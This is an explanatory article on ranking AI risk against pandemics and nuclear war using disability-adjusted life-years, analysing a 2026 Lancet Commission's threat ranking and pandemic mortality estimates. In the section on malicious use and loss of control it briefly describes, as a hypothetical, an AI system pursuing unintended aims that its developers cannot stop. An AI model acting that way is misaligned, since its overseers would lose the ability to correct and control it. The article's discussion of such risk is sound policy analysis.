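# Ranking AI risk against pandemics and nuclear war with burden-of-disease methods

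## What disease-burden measures count and how hazards are compared

Burden-of-disease methods measure how much healthy life people lose to each cause of illness, injury and death. Since the early 1990s health researchers have used them to compare problems as different as malaria, back pain and road accidents, and governments use the results to set priorities. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026), an article for the news site Health Policy Watch, reports that in October 2026 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* extended the method to nuclear war and the malicious use of artificial intelligence, listing them with pandemics and obesity in the same unit of lost healthy life.

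People were comparing these hazards before anyone had a unit for comparing them. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement whose signatories wanted work against "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear ...". The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and professors who study pandemics and nuclear technology.

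Listing AI risk "alongside" other risks doesn't imply that they are the same size. The reasons that Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, gave in the release don't concern size either. He said that the public had ignored pandemics before COVID-19 and that countries had managed to cooperate on nuclear risk. But the release's headline described the danger as "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, wrote in the *New York Times* that the signatories wanted AI considered a risk "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear war. Supporting these claims about magnitude would require a common scale. Disease-burden research offers the most developed candidate, so this section examines what its unit counts.

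### The DALY

One disability-adjusted life-year, or DALY, is one year of healthy life lost, whether to early death or to illness and disability. The total for any cause has two parts:

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, set out how researchers now calculate each part. For deaths, they take each age in turn and add up the results:

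years of life lost = number of deaths at that age × remaining life expectancy at that age

For a condition that lasts more than a year, the burden in any one year is:

years lived with disability = number of people living with the condition × disability weight

The disability weight runs from 0, for perfect health, to 1, for a state as bad as being dead. For an illness that lasts less than a year, researchers multiply the number of cases by the disability weight and by the fraction of a year the illness lasts.

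Global estimates use a single table of life expectancies for everyone. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington built its *Global Burden of Disease Study 2019 (GBD 2019) Reference Life Table* from the lowest death rates observed at each age among places with more than five million people. A death in a poor country therefore counts as the same number of lost years as a death at the same age in a rich one. Turner and colleagues point out that lives in poorer countries would count for less with local tables.

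In this table, a death at 20 loses about 69 years of life and a death at 80 about 13 (Madden 2026, *Covid-19 related excess mortality*). A death at 30 loses roughly 59, since nearly everyone alive at 20 is still alive at 30, with ten fewer years left. If one person dies at 30 and another lives for ten years with a condition weighted 0.2, the death adds 1 × 59 = 59 DALYs and the illness adds 10 × 0.2 = 2, for a total of 61. About thirty people would have to live with that illness for ten years to match the one death.

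DALY totals depend heavily on the age of the people who die. A million deaths at age 80 come to 13 million DALYs, and a million at age 20 come to 69 million, so a virus that kills mostly old people scores much lower than a bomb that kills people of all ages in a city, even at the same death toll. Madden ranked 32 countries by their losses in 2020 to 2022 and got almost the same order from deaths as from years of life lost, with rank correlations above 0.95. That result does not carry over to hazards with different victims, because all 32 countries faced the same virus.

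The disability weights are less well founded than the death counts. For the 2010 edition of the main study, researchers ran household surveys in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, along with an open web survey, and asked people which of two described individuals was healthier. Turner and colleagues report that answers were consistent across these very different populations. They report that the main criticism is that the question covers only health, so a lasting condition such as blindness may get too low a weight for its effect on a person's life. This limitation matters more for the hazards compared here. A nuclear war would also wreck governments, savings and schools, and DALYs count that damage only where it makes people ill or kills them. The formula also leaves out people who are never born.

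### The Global Burden of Disease study

Most DALY figures come from the Global Burden of Disease study, which IHME coordinates. It began in 1991–92, when the World Bank was preparing its first annual policy report on health and asked Christopher Murray, then at Harvard, to help identify the world's biggest health problems. In Stanford Medicine's *Christopher Murray on the Global Burden of Disease and the Hidden Threats* (2026), Murray describes those first estimates as back-of-the-envelope work. The study now has 19,000 collaborators in 167 countries. Murray directs IHME and also co-chaired the Lancet Commission, which partly explains why a report on nuclear war and AI uses a unit designed for disease.

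Governments and funders consult the study first when they want to know how big a problem is. Murray's team recently used AI agents to search government websites for evidence of this and found about 4,000 documents. Some concerned budgets and priorities, and others used the forecasts to decide how many specialist doctors to train.

*Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (GBD 2023 Disease and Injury and Risk Factor Collaborators, 2025), the October 2025 edition, draws on more than 310,000 data sources, including death registers, surveys and disease registries, and uses statistical models where records are thin. The collaborators estimate the world's loss in 2023 at 2.80 billion DALYs (uncertainty interval 2.57 to 3.08 billion), about a third of a healthy year per person. Ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries starve the heart of blood,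 accounted for 193 million.

The study includes estimates as well as counts. Death certificates can't show how much heart disease the world would have had without high blood pressure, so the collaborators estimate how much burden would have occurred if everyone's exposure had been at the level of least risk, and subtract that from the actual burden. By this method they attribute nearly half of all DALYs in 2023 to 88 risk factors. Disease-burden research was therefore comparing the real world with a hypothetical one well before the Lancet Commission did. However, estimates of blood pressure's effect on the heart are based on trials and long-term studies of patients, and no such studies exist for nuclear war.

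Forecasting has the same limit. *Burden of disease scenarios for 204 countries and territories, 2022–2050* (GBD 2021 Forecasting Collaborators, 2024) projects income, education, fertility and 68 risk factors forward and estimates how each disease would respond. This works well enough for diabetes, which has a trend to extend. The collaborators say that their framework "does not account for every possible future threat to human health".

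### Expected loss

To compare an event that may never happen with heart disease, an analyst needs a rule that turns a chance of harm into an amount of harm. The usual rule is expected loss, found by multiplying the probability of each possible outcome by its harm and adding up the results.

| Outcome | Probability | Harm in DALYs | Probability × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No event | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
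| Moderate event | 0.09 | 10 million | 0.9 million |
| Severe event | 0.01 | 500 million | 5 million |

The expected loss is 5.9 million DALYs a year, though no actual year has that loss and nine in ten have none. The severe event is about the size of COVID-19, which caused a loss of roughly 500 million DALYs according to Natalia Kanem, the commission's other co-chair, whom Anderson quotes. It has a one in a hundred chance of happening but accounts for about 85% of the expected loss, so doubling that probability nearly doubles the estimate.

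Very different hazards can also have the same expected loss. Suppose hazard A causes 1 million DALYs every year, and hazard B has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing 1 billion. Both have an expected loss of 1 million DALYs a year. Over eighty years, A causes 80 million DALYs, while B most likely causes none. If B's chance is the same each year and the years are independent, the probability that it causes no loss in eighty years is 0.999^80, or about 92%.

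Now suppose that B's true probability is unknown and the only evidence is those eighty quiet years. Such a record would be almost certain at a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000, likely at 1 in 1,000, and 45% likely at 1 in 100. It therefore does little to distinguish these cases, even though their expected losses range from 100,000 to 10 million DALYs a year. By the usual 95% standard, the record excludes only yearly probabilities above about 1 in 27.

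Even when the probabilities are known, it is unclear whether A and B should count as equal. A government that faces many separate hazards over many years will, on average, lose least by minimising expected loss. That argument weakens when one hazard could destroy the government or cut short the years over which losses would average out. People also don't seem to judge risks to their own lives by expected loss. Turner and colleagues discuss the quality-adjusted life-year, a measure related to the DALY that counts healthy years gained. Its standard form assumes that a person is indifferent between one certain extra year and an even chance of two years or nothing. Studies of such gambles consistently find that people are not indifferent.

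### A record, near misses and no event

Analysts can use records of pandemics over several centuries, with dates and rough death tolls, to estimate how often an outbreak of a given size occurs. Old death tolls are unreliable, and the world of 1918 lacked modern vaccines and mass air travel, but analysts who disagree about the estimates are still working from the same events.

Nuclear weapons have killed in war twice, at Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, when only one country had them. Two nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war with each other, so estimates of the harm have to come from models. The evidence on probability consists mostly of near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the false alarm of September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist. We can learn something from near misses about how often the first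 steps towards nuclear war occur, but much less about how often those steps would end in war, because they never have. Two analysts who agree that a serious near miss happens once a decade could still differ by a factor of twenty on the yearly chance of war. If one thinks that 1 in 50 near misses would end in war, the yearly chance is 1 in 500, and if the other thinks that 1 in 1,000 would, it is 1 in 10,000.

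No AI system has caused deaths on the scale of even a modest pandemic, so there is no AI catastrophe to count. The 2023 press release explicitly concerns advanced, future systems. The evidence consists of arguments about how such systems might behave or what people might do with them, some tests on present systems, and the opinions of people who have thought about the risk. According to Anderson, the Lancet Commission relied for its odds of extinction on experts and on superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Those records come from short-run questions whose outcomes are now known, and nobody has such a record on human extinction.

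Analysts face deep uncertainty when they cannot agree on the probabilities, or on the model that would give them. The interval around the estimate of 2.80 billion DALYs for 2023 reflects a different kind of uncertainty. The collaborators drew 250 sets of estimates from their models and reported the spread, and anyone who accepts the models will accept roughly the same spread. For an AI catastrophe, analysts dispute which model to use. Nuclear war seems to fall somewhere in between, since analysts agree fairly well on the history but little on what it implies.

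An analyst can calculate an expected loss under deep uncertainty, but the result will depend mostly on whose probability is used. Partly for this reason, some governments avoid a single total and place hazards in broad bands on a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against impact. A fair counterargument is that a government that refuses to estimate a probability still decides how much to spend on the hazard, and so acts as if it had an estimate. It may as well state one openly so that others can challenge it.

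The 2023 statement raises another difficulty whichever unit is used, because it compares the worst outcome of AI with the full range of outcomes of pandemics and nuclear war. It concerns AI's extinction risk, the probability that an event leaves no human survivors. Nearly all recorded pandemics, and many conceivable nuclear wars, fall far short even of a global catastrophe, an event that kills a large share of humanity or does comparable harm worldwide without causing extinction. A war that killed half the people alive, for example, would be a global catastrophe with four billion survivors. To test the comparison, an analyst would first have to decide whether to measure all three hazards by their chance of ending humanity or by their expected loss, and the two measures could well rank them differently.

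## The Lancet Commission's 2026 ranking of threats in DALYs

In an interview with Stanford Medicine, Murray traces the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health to his conversations with Richard Horton, the editor-in-chief of *The Lancet*, and Natalia Kanem, who then ran the United Nations Population Fund. COVID-19 was still spreading, climate change was getting a lot of attention, and Russia had just invaded Ukraine. They wondered whether pandemics, climate change and war were the whole list of major threats, and thought someone should check it against data.

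The commission was announced in *The Lancet* in December 2022. In IHME's statement that week, *Tackling the global health threats of the future* (2022), Murray gave pandemics, climate change, conflict, ageing populations, high body mass index and antimicrobial resistance as examples of what the commission would study. He mentioned neither AI nor nuclear weapons. The commissioners were to include current and former heads of state, leaders of public health institutions, major funders and youth representatives. Murray hoped to publish at the end of 2024.

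Murray now says that AI was on the commissioners' own list from the start, and that at first it drew "a lot of giggling". They paid attention to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who writes about catastrophic risks, and to the effective altruism movement, some of whose members think about the very distant future, but they tried to avoid what Murray calls "Star Wars type stuff". Murray puts the most emphasis on the use of AI to design a pathogen that is both lethal and highly transmissible. A natural virus that kills its hosts too quickly tends to stop spreading, but a person who wants to do harm doesn't need a virus to survive beyond its first wave.

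The commissioners also argued over how far ahead to look. Murray first spoke of looking to the middle of the century. The climate researchers wanted longer, because carbon emitted now will have effects for two or three hundred years. The group settled on 2100, which Murray admits is further than most people find comfortable.

Kanem and her colleagues launched the report on 11 October 2026 at the World Health Summit in Berlin, almost two years late. *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, undated podcast notes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had listed the Munich Security Conference in February as the place of publication.

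### What qualifies as a threat

The commission defines a threat as one of the largest causes of future health loss that policy can still change, according to the World Health Summit's summary of the launch session, *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*. *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026), from the Spanish news agency Europa Press, reports that the commissioners used an IHME risk analysis of 204 countries and territories to narrow hundreds of candidates to 17.

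At the launch, which Anderson covered, Kanem called this definition "deliberately inclusive" and said it explained why obesity and low educational attainment were on the same list as nuclear war. The 17 entries are therefore different kinds of thing, which matters when we try to add them up. Nuclear war is an event, smoking is a habit, high blood pressure is a bodily condition that leads to other diseases, and income inequality is a feature of whole societies.

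The commission arranges the threats as a pyramid with three levels:

- At the top are two threats that could cause human extinction by 2100: nuclear conflict followed by famine, and the malicious use of AI.
- In the middle are 15 "major catastrophic" threats. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, an article for the news site ScienceAlert, lists them all. Seven concern people's bodies and habits: obesity, smoking, heavy drinking, high blood pressure, poor mental health, malnutrition in children and unhealthy ageing. The others are natural pandemics, antimicrobial resistance, climate change, air pollution, low educational attainment, income inequality, conventional war and the collapse of international health aid.
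- At the bottom is the wider range of causes and risks that affect health over the century.

The middle level has a threshold of one billion DALYs, which the commission equates to two COVID-19 pandemics. Accounts differ on what has to exceed the threshold. Dockrill describes it as a billion *avoidable* DALYs. Anderson quotes Kanem describing it as a billion DALYs in the reference scenario, the loss the commission forecasts if present trends continue. These are different quantities, so a threat could pass one test and fail the other.

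The commission also uses "catastrophic" in a special sense, for any threat that exceeds the pyramid's threshold, including smoking. In June 2026 Murray told his Stanford interviewer that climate change was serious but "not a catastrophic risk of the century". Four months later the commission classed it as a major catastrophic threat. In June he was responding to young people's fears that the world would become too hot for humans to survive, which he did not think possible before 2100.

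### How to calculate amenable DALYs

The commission ranks threats by amenable DALYs, and the calculation for one threat goes roughly like this:

1. Describe a plausible best future and a plausible worst future for that threat. For climate change, the best future has about 1.8°C of warming and the worst has 4.4°C.
2. Estimate the DALYs that the world would lose in each future, and add up the years from 2025 to 2100.
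3. If the threat is an event that may never happen, multiply its harm by its probability, so that the total for each future is an expected loss.
4. Subtract the total for the best future from the total for the worst.

In short:

amenable DALYs = DALYs in the worst plausible future − DALYs in the best plausible future

The result for climate change is 1.89 billion DALYs. Most comparisons of disease use the expected burden, the loss that analysts forecast if present trends continue. The table uses three invented threats to show how much the two measures can differ, in billions of DALYs.

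| Invented threat | Best future | Reference forecast | Worst future | Amenable DALYs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic pain with no good treatment | 19 | 20 | 21 | 2 |
| A harmful habit that laws can change | 4 | 6 | 12 | 8 |
| A war that would cost 100 billion | 1 (1% chance) | 3 (3% chance) | 7 (7% chance) | 6 |

Chronic pain has by far the largest expected burden and the smallest amenable total. This case is realistic, since Murray says that medicine has little to offer for back and neck pain and that cases multiply as the world ages. Back pain is not listed under its own name among the 17 threats. A minister deciding where money could do the most good has reason to prefer the amenable figure, while the reference forecast better shows what is expected to hurt people most.

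Under this formula, the amenable total can exceed the expected burden, as it does for the war in the table (6 billion against 3 billion). Better policy could save at most 3 − 1 = 2 billion of the loss forecast for this invented world. The other 4 billion is extra loss that would occur if matters got worse than the forecast. Press reports nevertheless describe the amenable total as avoidable loss. Europa Press, for example, writes that preventing nuclear conflict could avert 9.35 billion DALYs, but that figure is the difference between a good century and a bad one, and probably not the saving from the present course.

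The result also depends on how bad a future the analysts consider plausible. A century of records limits that choice for smoking, but there is no such record for AI. A commissioner who thinks very bad AI futures are plausible will therefore produce a larger number than one who doesn't, even if they agree about the most likely future. Uncertainty about a threat tends to raise its score, because it widens the gap between the best and worst plausible futures.

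### The figures

Europa Press reports totals for AI and nuclear war, and a Chinese commentary gives the same totals. This table expresses each one as a number of COVID-19 pandemics, using the commission's figure of about 500 million DALYs per pandemic.

| Threat | Amenable DALYs, 2025–2100 | Equivalent in COVID-19 pandemics | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 billion | 46 | Dockrill |
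| Low educational attainment | 16.1 billion | 32 | Europa Press |
| Income inequality | 13.8 billion | 28 | Europa Press |
| Malicious use of AI | about 10.4 billion | 21 | Europa Press |
| Nuclear conflict | about 9.35 billion | 19 | Europa Press |
| Climate change | 1.89 billion | 4 | Europa Press |
| Naturally occurring pandemics | more than 1 billion | more than 2 | Dockrill |

Obesity here includes poor diet and low physical activity as well as high body mass index, which helps explain its lead. The climate figure is probably too low. It covers only direct harms that researchers can measure now, such as extreme heat and air pollution, and leaves out displacement, drought and effects on mental health. It also stops at 2100, although the commission expects the losses to continue.

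For scale, the commission forecasts that the world will lose 246 billion DALYs to all disease and injury between 2025 and 2100. That is about 3.3 billion a year, compared with 2.80 billion in 2023, as expected with a larger and older population. The figures in the table are not shares of this total, which describes one forecast future, because each is the difference between two other futures. The obesity figure equals 9% of 246 billion, for example, but this does not mean that obesity causes 9% of the world's health loss.

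The figure for natural pandemics is the weakest in the table for a comparison with AI and nuclear war, because the launch summary and the press accounts give only the threshold of 1 billion DALYs. Dockrill reports that obesity, education and inequality have the largest totals of the 15 middle-level threats, so the total for natural pandemics must be between 1 billion and the 13.8 billion for inequality. AI and nuclear war both fall within that range, so these reports don't establish whether natural pandemics rank above, below or between them.

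The pyramid and the DALY totals also rank the threats differently. Two threats are at the top of the pyramid because they could end humanity, but obesity, education and inequality all have larger DALY totals.

Some coverage confused the two orders. 凤凰网's *《柳叶刀》警告 ：AI比核武器更可能毁灭人类* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news portal Phoenix, claims in its headline that AI is more likely than nuclear weapons to destroy humanity. Its evidence is that the total for malicious AI, 10.4 billion, is larger than the total for nuclear weapons, 9.35 billion. Neither number is a probability of extinction. Malicious AI could have the larger total because it kills more people in events short of extinction, or because governments could do more to change its odds. The commentary also notes that the commission chose the measure to show where action would have the most effect, which is a good reason to doubt the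 headline.

### The 133 million deaths

The commission estimates deaths as well as DALYs for nuclear conflict, and says that preventing it could avert about 133 million deaths by 2100. This figure could be the toll of one hypothetical war, or an expected value, which is the toll multiplied by the probability of war.

The figure of 9.35 billion DALYs is almost certainly an expected value. Europa Press says it takes both impact and probability into account, and the World Health Summit summary calls the commission's measure "cumulative expected amenable" DALYs. The ratio of DALYs to deaths (9.35 billion ÷ 133 million, or about 70) can't confirm this, because multiplying both numbers by a probability leaves the ratio unchanged. For example, if a war would cause 7 billion DALYs and 100 million deaths and has a 5% chance of happening, the expected loss is 350 million DALYs and 5 million deaths,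 which is still 70 DALYs per death.

On the life table from the previous section, a ratio of 70 lost years per death corresponds to dying at about 19, while dying at 30, close to the median age of the world's population, means a loss of about 59 years. So either the victims in the commission's estimate are younger than the average person, as they might be in a famine that kills many children, or the total includes a lot of illness and injury among survivors. Longer life expectancies later in the century might also explain some of the difference.

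Quite different beliefs lead to the same expected value of 133 million deaths. A war that kills four billion people gives this result if its probability is about 3.3 percentage points higher in the worst future than in the best, and a war that kills 500 million gives it if the gap is about 27 points. Only the product of the death toll and the probability gap is public, so someone who disagrees with it can't tell whether the disagreement is about the odds of war or the famine that would follow.

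Europa Press reports 10.4 billion DALYs for malicious AI but no death toll. At 70 DALYs per death, that would be nearly 150 million expected deaths, but there is no particular reason to think that AI's victims would be the ages this ratio implies.

### Why the totals do not add up

The six exact figures in the table add up to about 75 billion DALYs, but that sum is meaningless because the commission calculated each threat separately and the same lost years appear under several headings.

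The simplest overlap is between causes of the same disease. Suppose 100 people are going to die of heart disease, and that removing obesity would prevent 30 of the deaths and removing high blood pressure would prevent 40. If the two causes work independently, removing both would prevent 58 deaths rather than 70, because 70% of the deaths remain without obesity, and 60% of those remain without high blood pressure, which leaves 42. The real number prevented would be lower still, because obesity raises blood pressure and some of the 40 are people whose blood pressure was high because of their weight.

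Social causes overlap even more. Low education and income inequality harm health mostly through other causes on the list, such as smoking, malnutrition and poor mental health. If a woman who left school early and smoked dies of a stroke at 60, her death could count toward the totals for education, inequality, smoking and high blood pressure.

Threats that kill many people at once overlap with nearly every other threat. Someone who would have died of a stroke at 80 would have lost 13 years. If a nuclear war kills that person at 20, the loss is 69 years and the stroke never happens. Adding the totals for nuclear war and high blood pressure would count 82 years for someone who can lose at most 69. This double counting has little effect on the commission's expected values, because a small probability of war removes only a small part of the later disease, but it would matter a great deal in a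 future where the war happened.

Dockrill reports that better schooling reduces the forecast burden both by making people healthier and by slowing population growth. The commission adds up DALYs for the whole population, and everyone alive loses some healthy years, so a future with fewer people has a lower total even if no individual is better off. Most people would not count that reduction as avoided illness. As an illustration, people now lose about a third of a healthy year each per year, so if better schooling meant 500 million fewer people alive during the last forty years of the century, the total would fall by 500 million × 40 × 1/3, or nearly 7 billion DALYs. Press reports don't show how much of the 16.1 billion comes from smaller populations.

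Comparisons with AI and nuclear war are awkward because a catastrophe can reduce births, and a future with fewer births has fewer DALYs. Analysts who compare futures with different numbers of people have to decide whether to count the missing births as a gain, a loss or neither, and the DALY has no rule for this.

### How much the probability matters

Murray told his Stanford interviewer that it probably does not matter whether the risk of extinction from AI is 1%, 5% or 10%, because any of these would be a real catastrophic risk. The difference doesn't affect whether AI belongs on the list, but it does affect AI's place in a ranking by DALYs.

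A rough calculation shows why. If extinction killed eight billion people at a cost of 60 DALYs each, the loss would be 480 billion. The amenable total for AI would then depend on the difference that policy could make to the probability:

| Probability gap between worst and best futures | Amenable DALYs | Place among the totals reported above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percentage points | about 1 billion | just at the threshold |
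| 1 point | 4.8 billion | below nuclear conflict |
| 5 points | 24 billion | slightly above obesity |
| 10 points | 48 billion | twice obesity |

AI's inclusion in the ranking is quite robust, since a gap of a fifth of a percentage point is enough to reach the threshold, but its rank is sensitive to the size of the gap. Increasing the gap from 1 percentage point to 5 would move malicious AI from fifth place to first in the table of reported totals.

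The commission took its odds from a 2022 forecasting tournament. Anderson reports that it quotes two figures for extinction caused by AI before 2100: 0.4% from superforecasters and 3% from AI specialists. With the same rough estimate of the DALYs lost to extinction, those odds would give 1.9 billion and 14.4 billion DALYs. The published total of 10.4 billion is between them. Extinction alone would produce that total if the gap were about 2.2 percentage points, and a smaller gap would be enough if the commission also counted smaller disasters. The total is therefore compatible with the tournament's odds, though many other combinations would fit.

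According to 凤凰网's commentary, Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist of the AI Now Institute, considers probability estimates of 10% or 20% unscientific because nobody can verify or falsify them. She was responding to the September 2026 argument over AI company employees' predictions, a month before the commission reported, but her objection applies equally to a total that depends on a probability of 0.4% or 3%. The commission could answer that leaving AI out would itself imply a probability close to zero.

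### Asteroids, supervolcanoes and mirror life

The commission left out three other hazards that might cause extinction. It judged asteroid strikes and supervolcanic eruptions too improbable before 2100. This is consistent with its own arithmetic. Using the rough estimate above of the DALYs lost to extinction, an extinction-level hazard must have at least a 1 in 500 chance of occurring this century to reach a billion expected DALYs. Policy would also have to be able to remove that risk, and it is hard to see how a government could make a supervolcano less likely to erupt.

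Mirror life would consist of organisms whose molecules have the opposite handedness to those of existing living things, and immune systems might not recognise them. After a talk Murray gave at Stanford, an audience member told him that the commission should have included mirror life. According to Dockrill, the commission's position is that nobody has yet made such an organism and that it is too early to put numbers on the danger.

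That answer is reasonable but somewhat inconsistent with the treatment of AI. There is no record of an AI catastrophe either, so the commission used probabilities from forecasters. It could have asked forecasters about mirror life too. The difference seems to be that AI systems exist and that forecasters in a tournament had already been asked about AI. If so, a hazard's place on the list depends partly on whether someone had already run a survey on it, and a hazard's absence from the list does not mean that the danger is smaller. The commission proposes a standing monitor to track threats and update the list, and the CSIS notes describe an annual review, so mirror life could be added later.

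### Malicious use, loss of control and engineered pandemics

The commission's AI entry covers people who use AI to do harm. Dockrill quotes it as "malicious AI, including using AI to create new bioweapons", and "including" implies other routes to harm. 凤凰网's commentary claims that bioweapons are the only route. Dockrill's version is more reliable because it quotes the commission directly, but both suggest that biological attack is central to the estimate.

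Loss of control is a different danger, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend and they can't stop it. It doesn't require a malicious person. Murray mentioned it separately in his interview, along with the manipulation of systems such as hospitals. To reduce the biological danger, he proposed measures such as regulating who can buy the ingredients for making DNA and monitoring those purchases. For systemic attacks, he suggested making hospitals more resilient. He thought that alignment, getting AI systems to do what people intend, was the hardest of these problems because companies cite competition with China as a reason not to slow down.

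The commission may have restricted its entry to malicious use for this reason, since its definition requires a threat that policy can change, though this is a guess. Under that definition, if nobody knows how to make loss of control less likely, its odds are similar in the best and worst futures, and its amenable total is small however probable it is. A low score could then mean that the danger is minor, or that it is serious and we have no means of reducing it.

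The tournament probabilities that Anderson gives are for extinction caused by AI in general, including loss of control, but the entry covers only malicious use. It is unclear from Anderson's account whether the commission reduced them before calculating its total. If it did not, the 10.4 billion DALYs cover AI as a whole, and the share for malicious use must be smaller.

A small correction could change the order. Malicious AI leads nuclear conflict by 10.4 billion DALYs to 9.35 billion, a gap of about 10% of the AI total. If loss of control accounted for more than about a tenth of the probability the commission used, and removing it shrank the total in proportion, nuclear conflict would move ahead. Many people who worry about extinction from AI think loss of control is much more than a tenth of the problem. They would say the commission has left out most of the problem or counted it under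 the wrong name.

The boundary with pandemics is just as awkward. The pandemics entry covers only natural outbreaks. Deaths from a virus that a group designs with an AI system come under malicious AI, but deaths from a similar virus designed without AI, or from a dangerous virus that escapes from a laboratory by accident, come under neither entry. Patients would see no difference between these cases, and hospitals, vaccine makers and health ministries would need much the same things in all of them.

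This division will also become harder to apply. As more biologists use AI for ordinary laboratory work, a growing share of engineered outbreaks will involve it in some way. The AI total would then rise even if engineered outbreaks became no more likely.

Grouping the threats by what kills people, instead of by the tool used, would give a different ranking. Suppose that most of the 10.4 billion DALYs for malicious AI come from engineered diseases. Natural and engineered outbreaks are separate events, so adding their DALYs involves much less double counting than adding those of obesity and high blood pressure. A combined pandemic entry would then total more than 1 billion DALYs plus most of the 10.4 billion, probably putting it above nuclear conflict and leaving only the remainder under AI. Pandemics could become the largest of the three hazards and AI the smallest, with no change in the evidence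 or the unit.

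## Pandemics: expected deaths estimated from past outbreaks

Researchers use an exceedance curve to turn the record of past outbreaks into an expected number of deaths a year. The curve gives the yearly chance of an outbreak of at least a given size.

### How to build an exceedance curve

Suppose that ten years of records contain seven years with no pandemic deaths and three bad years, with 1 million, 2 million and 20 million deaths. Sort the years from worst to best and divide each year's rank by the number of years:

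| Deaths in the year | Rank | Yearly chance of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 1 | 10% |
| 2 million | 2 | 20% |
| 1 million | 3 | 30% |

The area under this curve is the expected number of deaths a year. The curve's height is 30% for the first million deaths, 20% for the second million and 10% for the other 18 million, so the area is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 18 = 2.3 million. Dividing the 23 million deaths by ten years gives the same average, but the curve also shows that nearly 80% of it comes from the area beyond 2 million deaths, which depends on a single bad year.

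Real records have the same weakness, since even several centuries contain only a few very large pandemics. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, therefore simulated 100,000 versions of "next year". Most of them have worked for the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, and the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, has also published the study. The technical annexes to Disease Control Priorities' *Investing in Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness, and Response* explain the procedure, which goes roughly like this:

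1. Take the frequency of outbreaks from history. For pandemic influenza, the gap between one pandemic and the next averages about 30 years.
2. Draw the properties of each virus at random from ranges based on past outbreaks. An influenza virus can kill between 0.017% and 29% of the people who fall ill, with most draws near the bottom of that range.
3. Infect one person, in a place where animals are likely to pass on such a virus, and simulate its spread day by day through commuting and air travel. Vaccines and public health measures arrive after a delay.
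4. Count the deaths when transmission stops, then sort the 100,000 years as in the table above.

The result is an average of about 2.5 million deaths a year from respiratory pandemics. Influenza accounts for 1.6 million of these and new coronaviruses for most of the rest. Ebola and similar fevers add only 26,000 a year.

### What a 23% chance in ten years implies

The best-known figures from this work reached the public through the Commission on Investing in Health, which is separate from the commission that ranked the 17 threats. The economists Lawrence Summers and Dean Jamison led it, and *The Lancet* published its third report in October 2024 (Yamey, Bolongaita and colleagues, 2024, *The Commission on Investing in Health 3.0*). The commission estimates the chance of a pandemic that kills over 25 million people at 23% within ten years and 48% within 25 years (Joi, 2024, *Halving premature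 deaths by 2050 is within reach, says Lancet study*).

If the yearly chance is *p* and the years are independent, the chance of avoiding such a pandemic for ten years is (1 − *p*)^10. Setting this equal to 0.77 gives:

*p* = 1 − 0.77^(1/10) ≈ 0.026, or 2.6% a year

The chance over 25 years is then 1 − 0.974^25, or 48%, as the commission reported. This agreement doesn't independently confirm the estimate, because Madhav and colleagues used this formula to calculate both figures from one yearly probability. Jamison is also one of their co-authors.

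Multiplying 2.6% by 25 million gives 650,000 expected deaths a year. That is a floor, since it counts every such pandemic as if it killed exactly 25 million people. On a graph of the exceedance curve, the floor is a rectangle 25 million deaths wide and 2.6% high, and the curve continues to the right of it. Madhav and colleagues publish enough points to estimate the whole area in slices, treating the curve as a straight line between each pair of points:

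| Slice of the curve (deaths) | Yearly chance at the start and end of the slice | Area (expected deaths a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 million | about 6.8% to 4.2% | 550,000 |
| 10 to 25 million | 4.2% to 2.6% | 510,000 |
| 25 to 35 million | 2.6% to 2.0% | 230,000 |
| 35 to 68 million | 2.0% to 1.0% | 495,000 |
| 68 to 110 million | 1.0% to 0.5% | 315,000 |
| 110 to 220 million | 0.5% to 0.1% | 330,000 |

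The slices add up to 2.4 million deaths a year, and events above 220 million deaths account for most of the small remainder. Pandemics that kill more than 25 million people contribute about 2 million deaths a year, or 80% of the total. That figure is the 650,000 floor plus everything to the right of 25 million, so the floor is about a third of it.

About half of the simulated outbreaks kill around 120 people each. The 1.4% that kill more than 50 million cause 68% of all the deaths.

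Joi describes a pandemic of 25 million deaths as one on the scale of COVID-19, but COVID-19's toll depends on which deaths are counted. Governments had reported 6.5 million by the end of 2022. The World Health Organization estimated 14.8 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone, and Madhav and colleagues attribute 11 to 12 million of these directly to the virus. Their curve gives a 4.2% yearly chance of a pandemic that kills at least 10 million people, or 35% over ten years. The chance of "another COVID" within a decade could therefore be 23% or 35%, depending on whether the threshold is 25 million or 10 million deaths.

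### Estimates from other records

In *Pandemic risk*, Fan, Jamison and Summers (2018) applied the insurance industry's version of the method to influenza alone. For moderate pandemics, they used the record since the 1700s, which includes six that killed between 0.03% and 0.08% of the world's population. For severe ones, they fitted a curve to an insurance model. They estimated an average of 0.93 deaths per 10,000 people a year from severe pandemics and 0.05 from moderate ones, or about 720,000 deaths a year in total at the world's 2015 population. An earlier version, *The Inclusive Cost of Pandemic Influenza Risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2016), attributes about 95% of the expected cost to pandemics that would kill over 7 million people.

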